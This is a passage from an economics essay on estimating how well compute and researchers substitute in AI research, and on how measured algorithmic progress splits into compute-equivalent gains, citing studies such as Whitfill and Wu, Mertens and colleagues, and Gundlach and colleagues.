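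The two models account for 86 and 98 percent of the variation in compute per worker, but this close fit is weak evidence for them, because almost any two series that rise steadily will fit each other well.

An analyst could instead compare labs within the same year, which removes the effect of anything that influences them all equally. But this requires labs that face clearly different prices, and two San Francisco labs that hire from the same pool and rent the same chips face almost identical ones.

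### Labs choose their inputs

Another problem, which Jacob Marschak and William Andrews pointed out in 1944, is that a firm chooses its inputs using knowledge of its own productivity that an analyst lacks. Ackerberg and colleagues give the examples of a farmer who knows the soil's quality and a factory manager who expects machines to break down.

Suppose two AI labs initially differ only in know-how, and the better lab gets 20 percent more output from any given inputs. For either lab, doubling compute raises output by 10 percent. Investors notice the better lab's advantage, and it buys twice as much compute as the other. Its output is then 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32 times the other lab's. An analyst who sees only compute and output would attribute the whole 32 percent difference to the doubling of compute, which is over three times its true effect.

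Entry and exit add to the distortion. Pakes and Olley (1996), in *The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry*, studied an industry in upheaval, where a firm's productivity influenced both whether it closed and how much it invested. The same selection probably affects AI data. A lab with few chips gets noticed only if its methods are unusually good, while a well-funded lab gets noticed either way. The data would then make compute look less useful than it is.

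Estimating σ from prices avoids part of this problem, because know-how that makes compute and researchers equally more productive cancels out of the ratio of their marginal products. But know-how that favours one input can still bias the estimate. If researchers become more productive, for example, their wages tend to rise, and the lab also changes how much compute it gives each of them. In Oberfield and Raval's setting, this pulls the estimated σ towards 1, whether the true value is above or below 1.

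Economists have several remedies, each with its own demands on the data.

Fixed effects work if a firm's hidden advantage never changes. That assumption is hard to defend for AI labs, because their hidden know-how changes with every research success and whenever a senior researcher leaves for a competitor. Ackerberg and colleagues also report that fixed effects have often produced implausibly low estimates of what capital contributes.

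Another approach uses the conditions for cost minimisation, as in the worked example. It needs no data on output, which is a large advantage here, but it assumes that firms can adjust their inputs freely each year. Labs sign contracts for data centres years ahead, so this year's compute partly reflects the prices they expected when they signed.

Input prices can also serve as instruments, which are variables that shift a firm's choices but have no other connection to its productivity. If wages rise in one city for reasons unrelated to AI, an analyst can see how the labs there respond. This works only if prices differ between firms and the differences don't simply reflect better workers.

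Whitfill and Wu tried this with local wages for skilled labour, adjusted for exchange rates, and their estimates changed little. This is weaker support than it seems, because local wages have trended over the same years as the other variables, and in a city with several AI labs, the labs' own hiring may push wages up. When Whitfill and Wu also controlled for training compute, the F-statistic, which measures the instrument's strength, fell from 125 to 9.9. By a common rule of thumb, an instrument is weak if this figure is below 10.

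Pakes and Olley's method uses investment to infer hidden productivity. Among firms with the same capital, those that expect to be more productive invest more. An analyst can therefore assume that firms with the same capital and investment also have the same hidden productivity, and compare them.

Ackerberg and colleagues found a flaw in how the method estimates labour's contribution. Firms with the same capital and productivity would usually hire the same number of workers, which leaves no differences in labour from which to estimate its effect. Ackerberg and colleagues therefore estimate labour's contribution in a later step, using the order in which firms make decisions. For example, a factory that opens this year was planned last year, so it cannot be a response to this year's surprises.

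Both versions require a panel of many firms whose investment depends on only one hidden factor, but AI has few firms, and many hidden factors affect how much they invest. A lab might invest more because its research is going well, because investors are enthusiastic, or because a cloud company offered it chips in exchange for shares. In the estimates, all three would appear as higher productivity.

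### Prices and marginal products

Any estimate of σ from prices assumes that labs can buy as much of each input as they want at the price in the data, which they can't do during a chip shortage. Suppose that the posted rental price of compute falls by 20 percent, but the supplier has already allocated every chip. A lab's compute per researcher stays the same even though the relative price of compute has fallen, so the analyst concludes that σ is 0, whatever its true value.

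A chip may also be worth more to a lab than its rental price. A lab short of compute must choose between using a chip for experiments and using it to serve paying users. An experiment then costs the lab the revenue it gives up, which could be far above the rental price.

Wages are also hard to measure, because AI companies pay many of their researchers partly in shares, whose value can rise much faster than salaries. Whitfill and Wu use salary data and assume that salaries always make up 40 percent of total pay. If the true fraction were different but constant, the error would affect only the constant in the regression. If shares became a larger part of pay, the data understate how fast labour became more expensive. In the worked example, if the true relative price rose by 0.8 a year instead of 0.4, the estimate of σ with no bias would fall from 2 to 1.

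A lab that doubles its staff in a year also has to train the newcomers, which takes up experienced researchers' time, and wage figures don't include this.

Market power makes these problems harder to correct. *Robust Production Function Estimation when there is Market Power* (Jaumandreu, 2024) shows that estimators in the tradition of Pakes and Olley can fail when firms can influence the prices at which they sell or buy. The paper develops a version that tolerates market power and applies it to over 5,000 US manufacturing firms and 60,000 observations. Its tests find clear evidence of market power and reject a Cobb-Douglas function. A more flexible function, which also lets labour's productivity grow faster than that of other inputs, passes the tests and gives a σ below 1.

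AI labs buy most of their chips from Nvidia, so the chip market is far from the competitive market described in textbooks. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this, and note that estimates based on buying chips are close to those based on renting them. This agreement is useful evidence about the price, but it does not show that labs could have bought more chips at that price.

### Twenty-seven observations

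Jaumandreu's sample is more than 2,000 times the size of Whitfill and Wu's, which has 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. They come from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Labs treat most of the relevant figures as secrets, so Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of them:

| Input | How they obtained it |
|---|---|
| Training compute | Epoch AI's estimates, added up for each firm and year. In a year without a major release, the previous year's figure |
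| Experiment compute | One third of training compute for every firm and year, from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 |
| Staff | PitchBook headcounts, which include product and operations staff |
| Wages | Financial statements for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years. Job advertisements, salary websites and news reports for the rest |
| Price of compute | Cloud rental prices for the chips that each firm was probably using |

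Errors in the level of these figures have little effect on the estimate, because the regression constant would absorb the difference if experiment compute was always half of training compute instead of a third. A ratio that changes over time is a bigger problem. In the worked example, if the true ratio doubled over five years, compute per researcher would have grown by 0.94 a year instead of 0.8, and the σ that fits with no bias would be 2.35 instead of 2.

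The fixed ratio is especially a problem for the model in which experiments must be nearly as large as the newest models. The number of such experiments a lab can run depends on the ratio of experiment compute to training compute. Setting that ratio to one third everywhere makes the number constant by assumption. Whitfill and Wu point this out and warn that the estimate from this model "could be badly wrong".

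Errors in headcount cause a less obvious problem by pulling the estimate of σ towards 1. Where Whitfill and Wu have a lab's total spending on staff, they divide it by headcount to get the average wage, and they also divide compute by headcount to get compute per worker. If the headcount is 10 percent too high, both figures come out too low by the same proportion. Such errors make wages and compute per worker appear related even where they aren't.

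The results are fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, their baseline model's estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but a σ of 2.58 means the inputs are clear substitutes, while 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, is statistically consistent with 1.

One way to get more data is to study published research instead of companies. For *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) collected the compute cost and performance of 151 computer vision models from papers published between 2012 and 2021. They used a neural network to estimate each team's skill from its members' publication records. Their results suggest that deep learning research depends much more on capital than other US science and engineering does.

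This is evidence about the weight of compute in research, which is a different parameter from σ. Their theoretical model multiplies powers of capital and labour, so it assumes that σ is 1, although they also check their results under other values. Publication is also selective, because a paper describes the model that worked and may leave out the failed experiments that used compute.

### What economists have learned about capital and labour

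Substitution between capital and labour has received far more attention, and the best studies show how much good data can help. Oberfield and Raval use the US Census of Manufactures, which covers more than 180,000 plants in each census year. Because wages differ from place to place while equipment costs roughly the same everywhere, they can compare plants in the same industry and year to see how spending on capital relative to labour varies with the local wage.

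The slope of that relationship is σ − 1. If σ is 0.4, a plant in an area with 10 percent higher wages spends about 6 percent less on capital for each dollar it spends on wages. Because all the plants are from one year, national trends in technology can't produce the result. The wage gaps also last for decades, so plants have had time to adjust fully.

Local wages might still be high because local plants use unusual technology, so Oberfield and Raval use several instruments. The simplest is climate, because people accept lower pay to live somewhere pleasant and climate has little to do with how a factory combines machines and workers. Another is the growth of other local industries, which compete with the plants for workers. The estimates with and without instruments are similar, mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. Oberfield and Raval also take the local wage and each plant's wage bill from different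 sources to avoid the headcount problem described above.

*Micro Data and Macro Technology* gives a preferred range of 0.3 to 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in a single plant, and 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole. The range for manufacturing is higher because, when wages rise, plants that rely on machines can undercut those that rely on workers and take some of their customers. This shift accounts for about a third of all substitution. An earlier draft of the paper (Oberfield and Raval, 2014) put the manufacturing figure at about 0.7, now the top of the published range.

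The difference between plant-level and industry-level elasticities matters for AI too. Even if no single lab could replace compute with researchers, the field as a whole could shift towards labs and research areas that need less compute. An estimate based on one company's data would miss this shift.

Gechert and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates of the capital-labour σ from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close enough to 1 to make the convenient Cobb-Douglas function look reasonable. But selective publication accounted for much of that average. A negative σ makes no economic sense, so researchers who get one tend to try another specification. Noise also produces estimates that are far too high, but these don't look obviously wrong, so only the errors on the low side get discarded, which raises the average.

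Gechert and colleagues detected this selection from the standard errors. Without it, imprecise studies should be no more likely than precise ones to find a high σ, but they were more likely to. Correcting for selection lowered the average σ from 0.9 to 0.5. When Gechert and colleagues also gave more weight to the methods they consider best, the average fell to 0.3, with an upper confidence limit of 0.6.

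Even before these corrections, the estimates depended heavily on the method used. Those based on firms' choice of capital averaged 0.4, while those based on their choice of labour averaged twice that. Assumptions about technical change had little systematic effect across the studies, which suggests that the non-identification result may matter less in practice than in theory. This is only modestly reassuring for AI, where the technology and the relative price of compute have changed much faster than in manufacturing.

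There are too few estimates for AI research to test for publication bias, but Whitfill and Wu did publish a slightly negative one (−0.10), a kind of result that other authors have tended to leave out.

### Designs that would identify the elasticity

The most direct solution is to vary the inputs to research experimentally, as the scaling experiments did with the inputs to training. A company or funder could give many teams the same problem, such as reducing the compute needed to train a small model to a given loss. It would randomly assign the teams to four groups: a baseline, one with ten times the compute, one with ten times the researchers, and one with ten times both.

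The group with ten times both inputs shows how much research effort rises when the inputs stay in proportion, and how much of the extra effort is wasted because people work in parallel. The other two groups then determine σ and the weight of each input. With equal weights and no waste, ten times the compute alone would raise research effort 1.8-fold at σ = 0.5 and 4.3-fold at σ = 2, as in the earlier CES table. A trial of reasonable size could detect that difference.

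A trial that randomly assigns inputs to teams breaks the link between a team's hidden ability and its inputs. It also measures output directly, so it needs no prices, and it can be short enough that technology hardly changes. Whitfill and Wu say they plan trials of this general kind.

The main weakness of this trial is its small scale. Teams working on small models can test every idea with little compute, while the argument that compute limits research is about ideas that need enormous tests. Experimenters could repeat the trial with larger and larger target models. If a given amount of compute achieves less as the models grow, they would have measured the bias that company records can't separate from σ. Such trials would be expensive, and the largest would use chips that the company needs for its products.

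The alternative is to wait for a sudden change in compute supply that is unrelated to the labs' research. A fire at a chip factory or a delayed power connection might cut one lab's compute and leave its competitors unaffected. Analysts could then compare the labs' progress before and after the cut.

The cut in compute would have to be large. The table shows how much research effort remains when compute falls but the number of researchers stays the same, again with equal weights.

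| σ | Compute falls by half | Compute falls by 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 percent | 18 percent |
| 1 | 71 percent | 32 percent |
| 2 | 73 percent | 43 percent |

If compute falls by half, the three cases are almost impossible to tell apart because measurements of research progress are so rough. A small cut shows how important compute is at the current mix of inputs, but gives little information about how that importance grows as compute becomes scarce, which is what σ describes.

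Government restrictions on chip exports can cause larger changes, and they affect some countries' labs much more than others'. However, labs that expect the restrictions can stockpile chips, which hides the effect for a while. In the first months after any disruption, a lab has not had time to hire people or redesign its experiments, so researchers will seem worse at replacing compute than they would eventually be. After two years, the lab may have invented methods that need less compute, and the analyst again has to separate substitution from biased technical change.

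## Measuring algorithmic progress as a multiplier on compute

Researchers have better records for the first production function, which turns inputs into a trained model. For hundreds of models they know the release date, some benchmark scores and, at least roughly, the training compute. They have used these records mainly to estimate how fast algorithms improve, and most of this work starts from one formula:

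capability = F(A × C)

C is training compute, A is the quality of the algorithms, and F can be any increasing function. The product A × C is called effective compute. Better training data also raises A, because the formula has no separate term for data.

### An elasticity of 1 by assumption

The formula settles the elasticity of substitution before anyone collects data:

1. F is increasing, so two combinations give the same capability exactly when their products are equal. Every isoquant therefore has the form A × C = constant.
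2. The marginal product of A is F′(AC) × C, and that of C is F′(AC) × A. F′ cancels out of their ratio, which leaves C/A.
3. The trade-off rate therefore equals the ratio of the inputs. When one changes by 1 percent, so does the other, and σ = 1.

For any F, a developer that loses half its compute needs algorithms twice as good to compensate, whether it started with ten chips or a million.

Researchers who fit this formula estimate how fast A grows but assume how well it replaces C. Historical data may be of little use for testing that assumption. Suppose that A and C both tripled every year, and that capability depends on some combination of them, Q. Q could be a Cobb-Douglas function, Q = A^0.5 × C^0.5, which has the same isoquants as A × C, or a CES function with equal weights and σ = 0.5. Q triples every year under both functions, so both fit the past perfectly. If compute then stops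 growing while A keeps tripling, Q rises about 16-fold in five years under the Cobb-Douglas function but at most doubles under the CES function.

Real models are less neatly balanced, so the data contain some information about σ. To extract it, researchers have to check whether a method's gain is the same at every scale of training, as the formula requires. The estimates that follow assume that it is.

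### Fitting a trend to many models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard sets of text, and fitted a scaling law in which parameters and tokens become more effective at a constant yearly rate. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold gain per year (1.8 to 5.3). The estimate covers only pretraining up to 2023. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's rate is similar, at 3.5-fold per year.

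A single time trend implies that all labs have equally good algorithms at any given moment. Parker Whitfill has objected that this assumption can badly bias the result. According to Epoch AI's essay on software progress, whose author made the same assumption in an earlier paper, the true growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of the estimate.

Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold. A large lab uses ten times as much compute as a small one and has algorithms three times as good, so its effective compute is 30 times as large. An analyst who wrongly assumes that both labs have equally good algorithms attributes the whole lead to the tenfold difference in compute, and so concludes that compute is about 1.5 times as powerful as it is. The analyst then attributes nearly all progress over time to growth in compute and estimates that algorithms improve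 only 1.3-fold a year, not threefold.

Now suppose the small lab has the better algorithms, perhaps because nobody would have noticed a small lab without them. Compute then looks half as powerful as it is, and the same calculation gives an algorithmic gain of 29-fold a year, although the true gain is threefold in both cases.

One remedy is to estimate a separate level of efficiency for each developer. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured capability by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, converted to log-odds, ln(score/(1 − score)). They explained differences in this measure by the model's training compute, its developer and which of three periods it was released in.

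Ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. At equal compute, the log-odds were 0.69 higher for models from the last period than for those from the first, so better algorithms had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19.5 months apart, so the gain was about 3.5-fold a year.

The agreement with earlier estimates is less reassuring than it looks. Mertens and colleagues also ran the regression on parts of their data, and applying the same arithmetic to those coefficients gives very different rates:

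| Models in the regression | Rise in log-odds from ten times the compute | Algorithmic gain, first to last period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 0.79 | 7.5-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 122 from major developers | 0.89 | 2.2-fold | 1.6-fold |
| The 61 of these with less compute | 1.10 | 1.7-fold | 1.4-fold |
| The 61 of these with more compute | 0.47 | 51-fold | 11-fold |

The estimates in the second and third rows are statistically compatible with no progress. The last row is high mainly because compute had a weaker effect in that group, so matching the same improvement in scores would take far more of it. A steady yearly rate is also doubtful, because in the full sample the entire gain had appeared by the middle period, which ended in June 2024. The regression leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and accounted for much of the progress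 in late 2024.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes a different route and estimates the effect of compute separately, from models that differ in little else. It starts from

capability = k·ln C + b

where capability is the score that combines many benchmarks, k is the effect of compute, and b rises as algorithms improve. Meta trained the models within each generation of its Llama family with the same recipe but different amounts of compute. Three generations, with four models each, gave values for k of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, an average of 0.168. With k fixed at this average, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

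The weak point is k, which affects the calculation twice. A lower k attributes less of the observed progress to compute, which leaves more for b, and it also makes each unit of b equivalent to more compute. The values of k from the first two Llama generations imply gains of 5-fold and 4-fold a year, while the value from Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold. This spread and the statistical error together give a range of 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to drop it. All three values of k come from one company's models, and the method applies them to everyone else's.

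AI companies can make better estimates, because they can train models of several sizes with last year's methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses how they turn such runs into a yearly figure and illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 operations. It then extends the scaling curve of its 2025 methods to estimate how much compute they would have needed for the same performance, say 10^26 operations. Dividing the second number by the first gives a gain of about 3.3. Davidson suspects that the rumoured gains of "10x/year" come from calculations like this. Such calculations compare the methods at the newer, larger scale. If the new methods help more in larger runs, the result overstates what the company would have gained on fixed compute.

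### Following the cheapest model

The other common method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reach it with less and less compute, and measure how fast the requirement falls. Epoch AI's essay calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. It assumes less about how compute raises capability, but each line passes through only a few models, and some of the slopes imply absurd gains of 30,000-fold a year.

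Mertens and colleagues, for example, adjusted MMLU-Pro scores for random guessing and then looked for the smallest training run that produced a score of at least 15 percent. Among major developers, the compute required fell from 10^23.1 operations for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B, a 50-fold reduction. When they included small developers, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold. Over two years, these reductions would equal yearly gains of 7-fold and 90-fold.

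However, Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and training what was left to imitate the original. The 10^21.4 operations appear to cover only this last stage. Much of the apparent saving is compute that Nvidia had already used to train the larger model.

This method's estimates also reflect luck. Mertens and colleagues found that, even within one company and after allowing for release dates, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. If efficiency follows a lognormal distribution with this spread, the most efficient of 100 models will typically need only a quarter of the compute that the most efficient of 10 needs to reach the same score. A tenfold increase in the number of models on a leaderboard would therefore typically cut the minimum compute needed for a given score to a quarter, even if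 methods didn't improve.

These problems help explain the highest of the recent estimates. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) estimates a gain of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for developers catching up with a capability others have already reached. Part of the difference from the frontier rates is probably real, because these developers can train on a stronger model's outputs and already know which methods worked. The catch-up rate is the right one for predicting how soon a small company can reproduce today's best model, but it is a poor guide to how much a leading lab can improve with a fixed stock of chips, since that lab has no stronger model to copy.

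A comparison at equal compute gives a lower figure. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored far higher on MMLU, an older version of the same exam. Epoch AI's essay uses the scores of other GPT models to convert this gap into an equivalent difference in compute, and estimates algorithmic progress at 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

### Why the rates disagree

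| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining loss, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | The rate they use for forecasting | 3.5-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues, full sample | MMLU-Pro scores, without reasoning models | About 3.5-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | The most capable models | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
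| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | The models with the best algorithms for their time | 9-fold (3 to 40) |
| Epoch AI's essay | A best guess that includes post-training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| Scher (2025) | Catching up with an existing capability | 16-fold to 60-fold |

The two Rosetta Stone rows use the same data and the same k, and differ only in which models count as the frontier. The first follows the models with the highest capability, some of which rank there because they are very large. The second follows the models with the highest b, meaning the most capability for their compute.

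Leaving out post-training can make estimates of algorithmic progress too high or too low. Companies publish too little about it for anyone to estimate a trend, so most datasets record little more than pretraining compute. If post-training grew from almost nothing to half of all training compute within a year, total compute would be twice the recorded amount, and the analyst would wrongly credit the missing factor of 2 to algorithms. A measured 6-fold gain would really be 3-fold. But a study without reasoning models also misses improvements in post-training methods, which lowers its estimate. Epoch AI's essay gives a guess of 10-fold, based on what it describes as a personal judgement that a full count would raise the rate.

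Benchmarks add a smaller upward bias. Developers train models for the kinds of tasks that benchmarks measure, so scores can improve faster than usefulness.

A several-fold gain each year at the frontier is well supported, since different data and methods lead to it. Any more exact figure depends mostly on how much effect the analyst assumes compute has.

### Splitting progress between compute and algorithms

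Economists have long used growth accounting to study the growth of whole countries. They calculate how much output should have grown because of measured inputs, such as machines and workers, and attribute the rest, called the residual, to technology. For AI, the measured input is training compute, and the residual combines the effects of algorithms, data and anything else.

In the A × C model, if capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the split depends only on two growth rates:

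algorithms' share = ln g_A / (ln g_A + ln g_C)

Here g_A and g_C are the factors by which algorithms and training compute grow each year. The table gives algorithms' share for several combinations.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Compute grows 4-fold a year | Compute grows 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 44 percent | 73 percent |
| 6-fold | 56 percent | 82 percent |
| 10-fold | 62 percent | 85 percent |

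*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) separates the contributions of compute and algorithms for professional work instead of benchmarks. In a preregistered experiment, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers completed tasks with the help of one of 13 language models. Each year of model progress cut the time they needed by 8 percent. Merali attributes 56 percent of the gain to compute and 44 percent to algorithms, as shown in the table's first cell.

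Mertens and colleagues give compute a much larger role. The best model in their first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with 10^23.9 operations and a score of 30 percent. The best in their last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with an estimated 10^27.6 operations and a score of 85 percent. They divide the rise in log-odds as follows (the parts do not quite add up because of rounding):

| Source of the change | Log-odds |
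|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Algorithmic progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| OpenAI's efficiency compared with Meta's | +0.3 |
| Factors specific to the two models | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

Compute accounts for more than the entire rise, because GPT-4.5 performed poorly for its size. The paper's headline figure, that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance, refers to the level of the top scores, not their growth.

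This result depends heavily on the two endpoints. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and was stronger than Llama 2 70B, so starting the comparison there would show a much smaller increase in compute than the 5,000-fold in the table. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute, and Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website lifearchitect.ai for large proprietary models like this one. If the true figure were ten times lower, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1. They repeated the analysis without the models from that source, and compute still dominated. The size of compute's contribution is therefore uncertain, but the finding that it dominated is fairly solid for ordinary language models up to early 2025.

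### Kaplan's claim that algorithms have dominated

By contrast, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, says that many took far less and that outsiders have usually overestimated the figure (自由時報, *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, 2026).

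If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, that model used at least 40 times as much compute as most of the 2026 Claude models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that GPT-4.5 scores 137 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, while the Claude models from June 2026 onwards score between 170 and 179. If the estimate is too high, the reduction in compute was smaller, but compute also contributed less than Mertens and colleagues found. Either correction would narrow the gap between the two accounts.

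The word "most" allows for exceptions. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification from McCandlish that the count includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov replies that the largest Claude models may still have used more than 10^26 operations. If they did, algorithms have replaced compute more clearly just behind the frontier than at it.

The two accounts also differ in scope, since Mertens and colleagues stop in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, whereas Kaplan counts gains from reinforcement learning. These gains can be large even when pretraining adds almost nothing. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. Algorithms' share of progress also depends on how fast compute grows, and Epoch AI's essay observes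 that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute. In the table of shares above, a slowdown in compute growth from 4-fold to 1.5-fold a year raises algorithms' share from 56 to 82 percent, even if algorithms improve no faster than before.

Outsiders cannot check Kaplan's claim with their own growth accounting, because they would need the training compute of each model, and an upper limit for most of them is not enough. Anthropic also did not break down the gain by method, 自由時報 reports. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic have published do not settle the matter either. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, but a plot of loss against dates cannot show how much of that drop came from larger training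 runs, better algorithms or better data.

Even if Kaplan is right, we can't infer σ from fast growth in A. Algorithms would account for most progress in any period when they improved quickly and training compute grew slowly, whether the two are substitutes or complements. Kaplan's one prediction directly about substitution is that, as AI research becomes more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single run. This is always possible in the A × C model, but if σ is below 1, the cap on compute would eventually hold the developer back.

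He also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Labs still need large amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, according to 凤凰网. Experiments belong to the second production function, so a lab can use less compute per training run and still need more chips. Synthetic data makes compute harder to count in the first. If a lab generates training text but counts only the compute used to train on it, the improvement looks like a rise in A, although part of it came from the compute used to generate the text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves distilled models out of its estimate for the same reason.

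## What the measured algorithmic gains consist of

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds it hard to believe that algorithms improve tenfold every year. At that rate, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier, but according to the article, the two models' algorithms don't look that different.

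In the A × C formula, A includes every improvement that measured compute doesn't explain, so two things besides new algorithms could have inflated it. Some methods may help more in larger training runs, so their benefit would have grown as developers bought more compute. The training data also improved.

### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account, one method at a time, for the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 implied by Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate. They measured each method's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match the improvement without the method.

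The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind nearly all current language models, and during training it processes all the tokens in a passage in parallel. Gundlach and colleagues took a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Modern component | Older component | Gain |
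|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a procedure for adjusting parameters | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | Under 1.05-fold |

These gains are small, and they overlap. When the team put back four older components at once, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, well below the 3.55 times predicted from the separate results. The older components apparently worked better with each other than with modern ones, so multiplying separately measured gains overstates their combined effect.

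The complete modern package was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before the Transformer and reads text one token at a time. The team then added estimates from other research: 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, 3-fold for better datasets, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these gains come to 76-fold, almost 300 times too small to explain the 22,000-fold gain.

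### A gain that grows with compute

The missing factor might appear only in larger models. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, all on the same collection of web text. The experiments ranged from 10^13 to 10^18 operations, although the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17. The best losses followed these curves:

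Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2/C^0.093

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067

The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage widens. The size of the advantage follows from the two formulas:

1. Let C be the Transformer's compute and C_L the compute an LSTM needs to match it. Equal losses require 39.7/C_L^0.067 = 86.2/C^0.093.
2. Solving for C_L shows that it grows as C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39.
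3. The gain is C_L/C, so it grows as C^0.39.

These are the paper's revised curves. The first version implies a similar exponent. Epoch AI quotes gains from that version of 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. The gain rises 4.1-fold as compute rises 30-fold, so the exponent is ln 4.1/ln 30, or about 0.42. Extrapolating to 10^23 operations gives a gain of about 6.3 × 10^(8 × 0.42), or roughly 14,000-fold. This is the same order of magnitude as the first version's total of over 20,000-fold, which also counts some other innovations.

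| Transformer's training compute | Gain over an LSTM, first version (C^0.42) | Gain over an LSTM, revised curves (C^0.39) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6.3-fold | 6.2-fold |
| 3 × 10^16 | 26-fold | 23-fold |
| 10^18 | 110-fold | 90-fold |
| 10^20 | 760-fold | 540-fold |
| 10^23 | 14,000-fold | 7,900-fold |

A method like this, whose gain grows with training compute, is a scale-dependent innovation. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* had already classified methods as compute-dependent or compute-independent, but the scaling curves also measure how strongly the gain depends on compute.

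Gundlach and colleagues identify one other strongly scale-dependent change, the move from Kaplan's advice on model size and data to Chinchilla's. Kaplan's advice made models too large for the amount of text they were trained on, and the waste grows with compute. At 10^20 operations, the two approaches are about equally good. At 1.3 × 10^22, the level the team uses for 2023, following Chinchilla cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. That figure comes from the original Chinchilla formula, in which Besiroglu and colleagues later found errors. The corrected formula gives a factor of about 2.4, but the correction makes little difference to the total.

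The revised paper explains the gains up to 2023 as follows:

| Source | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72 percent |
| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7-fold | 16 percent |
| Innovations that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12 percent |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100 percent |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the revised total. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, still gives the earlier total of 6,930-fold, twice the revised figure, with a scale-dependent share close to 90 percent.

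### Progress without new algorithms

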